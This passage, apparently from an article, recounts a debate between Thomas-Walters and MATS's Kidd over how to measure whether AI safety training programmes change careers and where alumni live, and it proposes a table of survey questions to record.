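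Consent is another difficulty, because applicants gave their details to get a place. Thomas-Walters says programmes would need either fresh consent or a documented legal justification, and should remove names before the analysis. New application forms could include a consent box.

### What the organisers replied

Kidd's main reply was that MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some of them would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters answered that this would make the study easier. Outsiders can see how long someone takes to get a first job in the field, so an evaluator could check whether fellows found jobs sooner than applicants who were narrowly rejected. That seems right, and MATS could do it without changing how it selects people.

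Kidd had stronger objections to a commenter's suggestion that MATS admit one cohort partly by lottery. Mentors choose their own fellows, so MATS can't make them accept someone at random. Kidd also expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, and thinks that giving the best mentors even slightly weaker fellows could have serious consequences. These are good reasons not to hold a lottery, but, as Thomas-Walters replied, they don't apply to a study of past cohorts. The commenter who had suggested the lottery agreed.

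The two disagreed more about who should evaluate the programmes. Kidd thought Coefficient Giving's unpublished reviews of MATS might be better than an independent study, because judging the value of safety research takes technical knowledge that few evaluators have. After others objected, Kidd clarified that a capable independent team would be preferable but hard to hire. Thomas-Walters wanted the funder's reviews published so that other programmes could learn from them. Kidd's argument is much weaker for recording where alumni live and who employs them, because an outsider needs very little technical knowledge to do that.

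Another commenter shared the concern raised about ML4Good, that comparing people near the cutoff reveals little about the few who matter most. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the largest difference for applicants near the cutoff.

Both points could be true. Suppose an exceptional person's work is worth 20 times as much as an ordinary participant's. A camp that raises the exceptional person's chance of joining the field from 90% to 95% adds as much as one that raises an ordinary participant's chance from 0% to 100%. No study of this size could detect the increase from 90% to 95%. Thomas-Walters accepted that the method gives an estimate only for people near the cutoff. That estimate can help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist.

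A programme could also run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. To prevent this, Thomas-Walters recommends publishing the definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data. Ideally, whoever judges what counts as an AI safety job shouldn't know which people the programme admitted.

### What a survey would need to ask about location

Programmes already collect some of the necessary information on their application forms. They would need to keep it, ask applicants they narrowly rejected the same questions as alumni, and look up anyone who didn't answer.

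| What to record | When | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| City and country of residence, and where the person hopes to work | At application | Separates people who moved from those who already lived there or planned to go |
| Countries where the person can work without a visa | At application | Shows who had a real choice between London, the EU and the Bay Area |
| Score, decision and reason for any rejection | At the decision | Identifies near-miss applicants and removes those rejected over visas |
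| Other programmes attended, with dates | At application and at follow-up | Prevents double counting and shows which rejected applicants trained elsewhere |
| City where the person does most of their work | Eighteen months after the decision | Avoids relying on the employer's head office |
| Employer, type of work and any second role | At the same follow-up | Allows one person to count under two destinations, or under work outside AI safety |
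| Who pays for the position | At the same follow-up | Separates jobs from extensions and paid placements |
| Main reason for moving or staying | At the same follow-up | Distinguishes a job offer from a visa, a partner or pay |
| Source of the answer and date of the last check | At the same follow-up | Shows which entries come from old profiles and which people nobody could trace |

Programmes would also have to use the same definitions, or nobody could combine their results. Thomas-Walters thinks most of the infrastructure could come from Talent Commons, a database that the organisation Kairos is building to share information about participants and job applicants with their consent. Kidd suggested a database of everyone working in AI safety that would record how they got there. It would show where people in the field had trained, but it would miss the same alumni that surveys miss unless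 it included people who had left.
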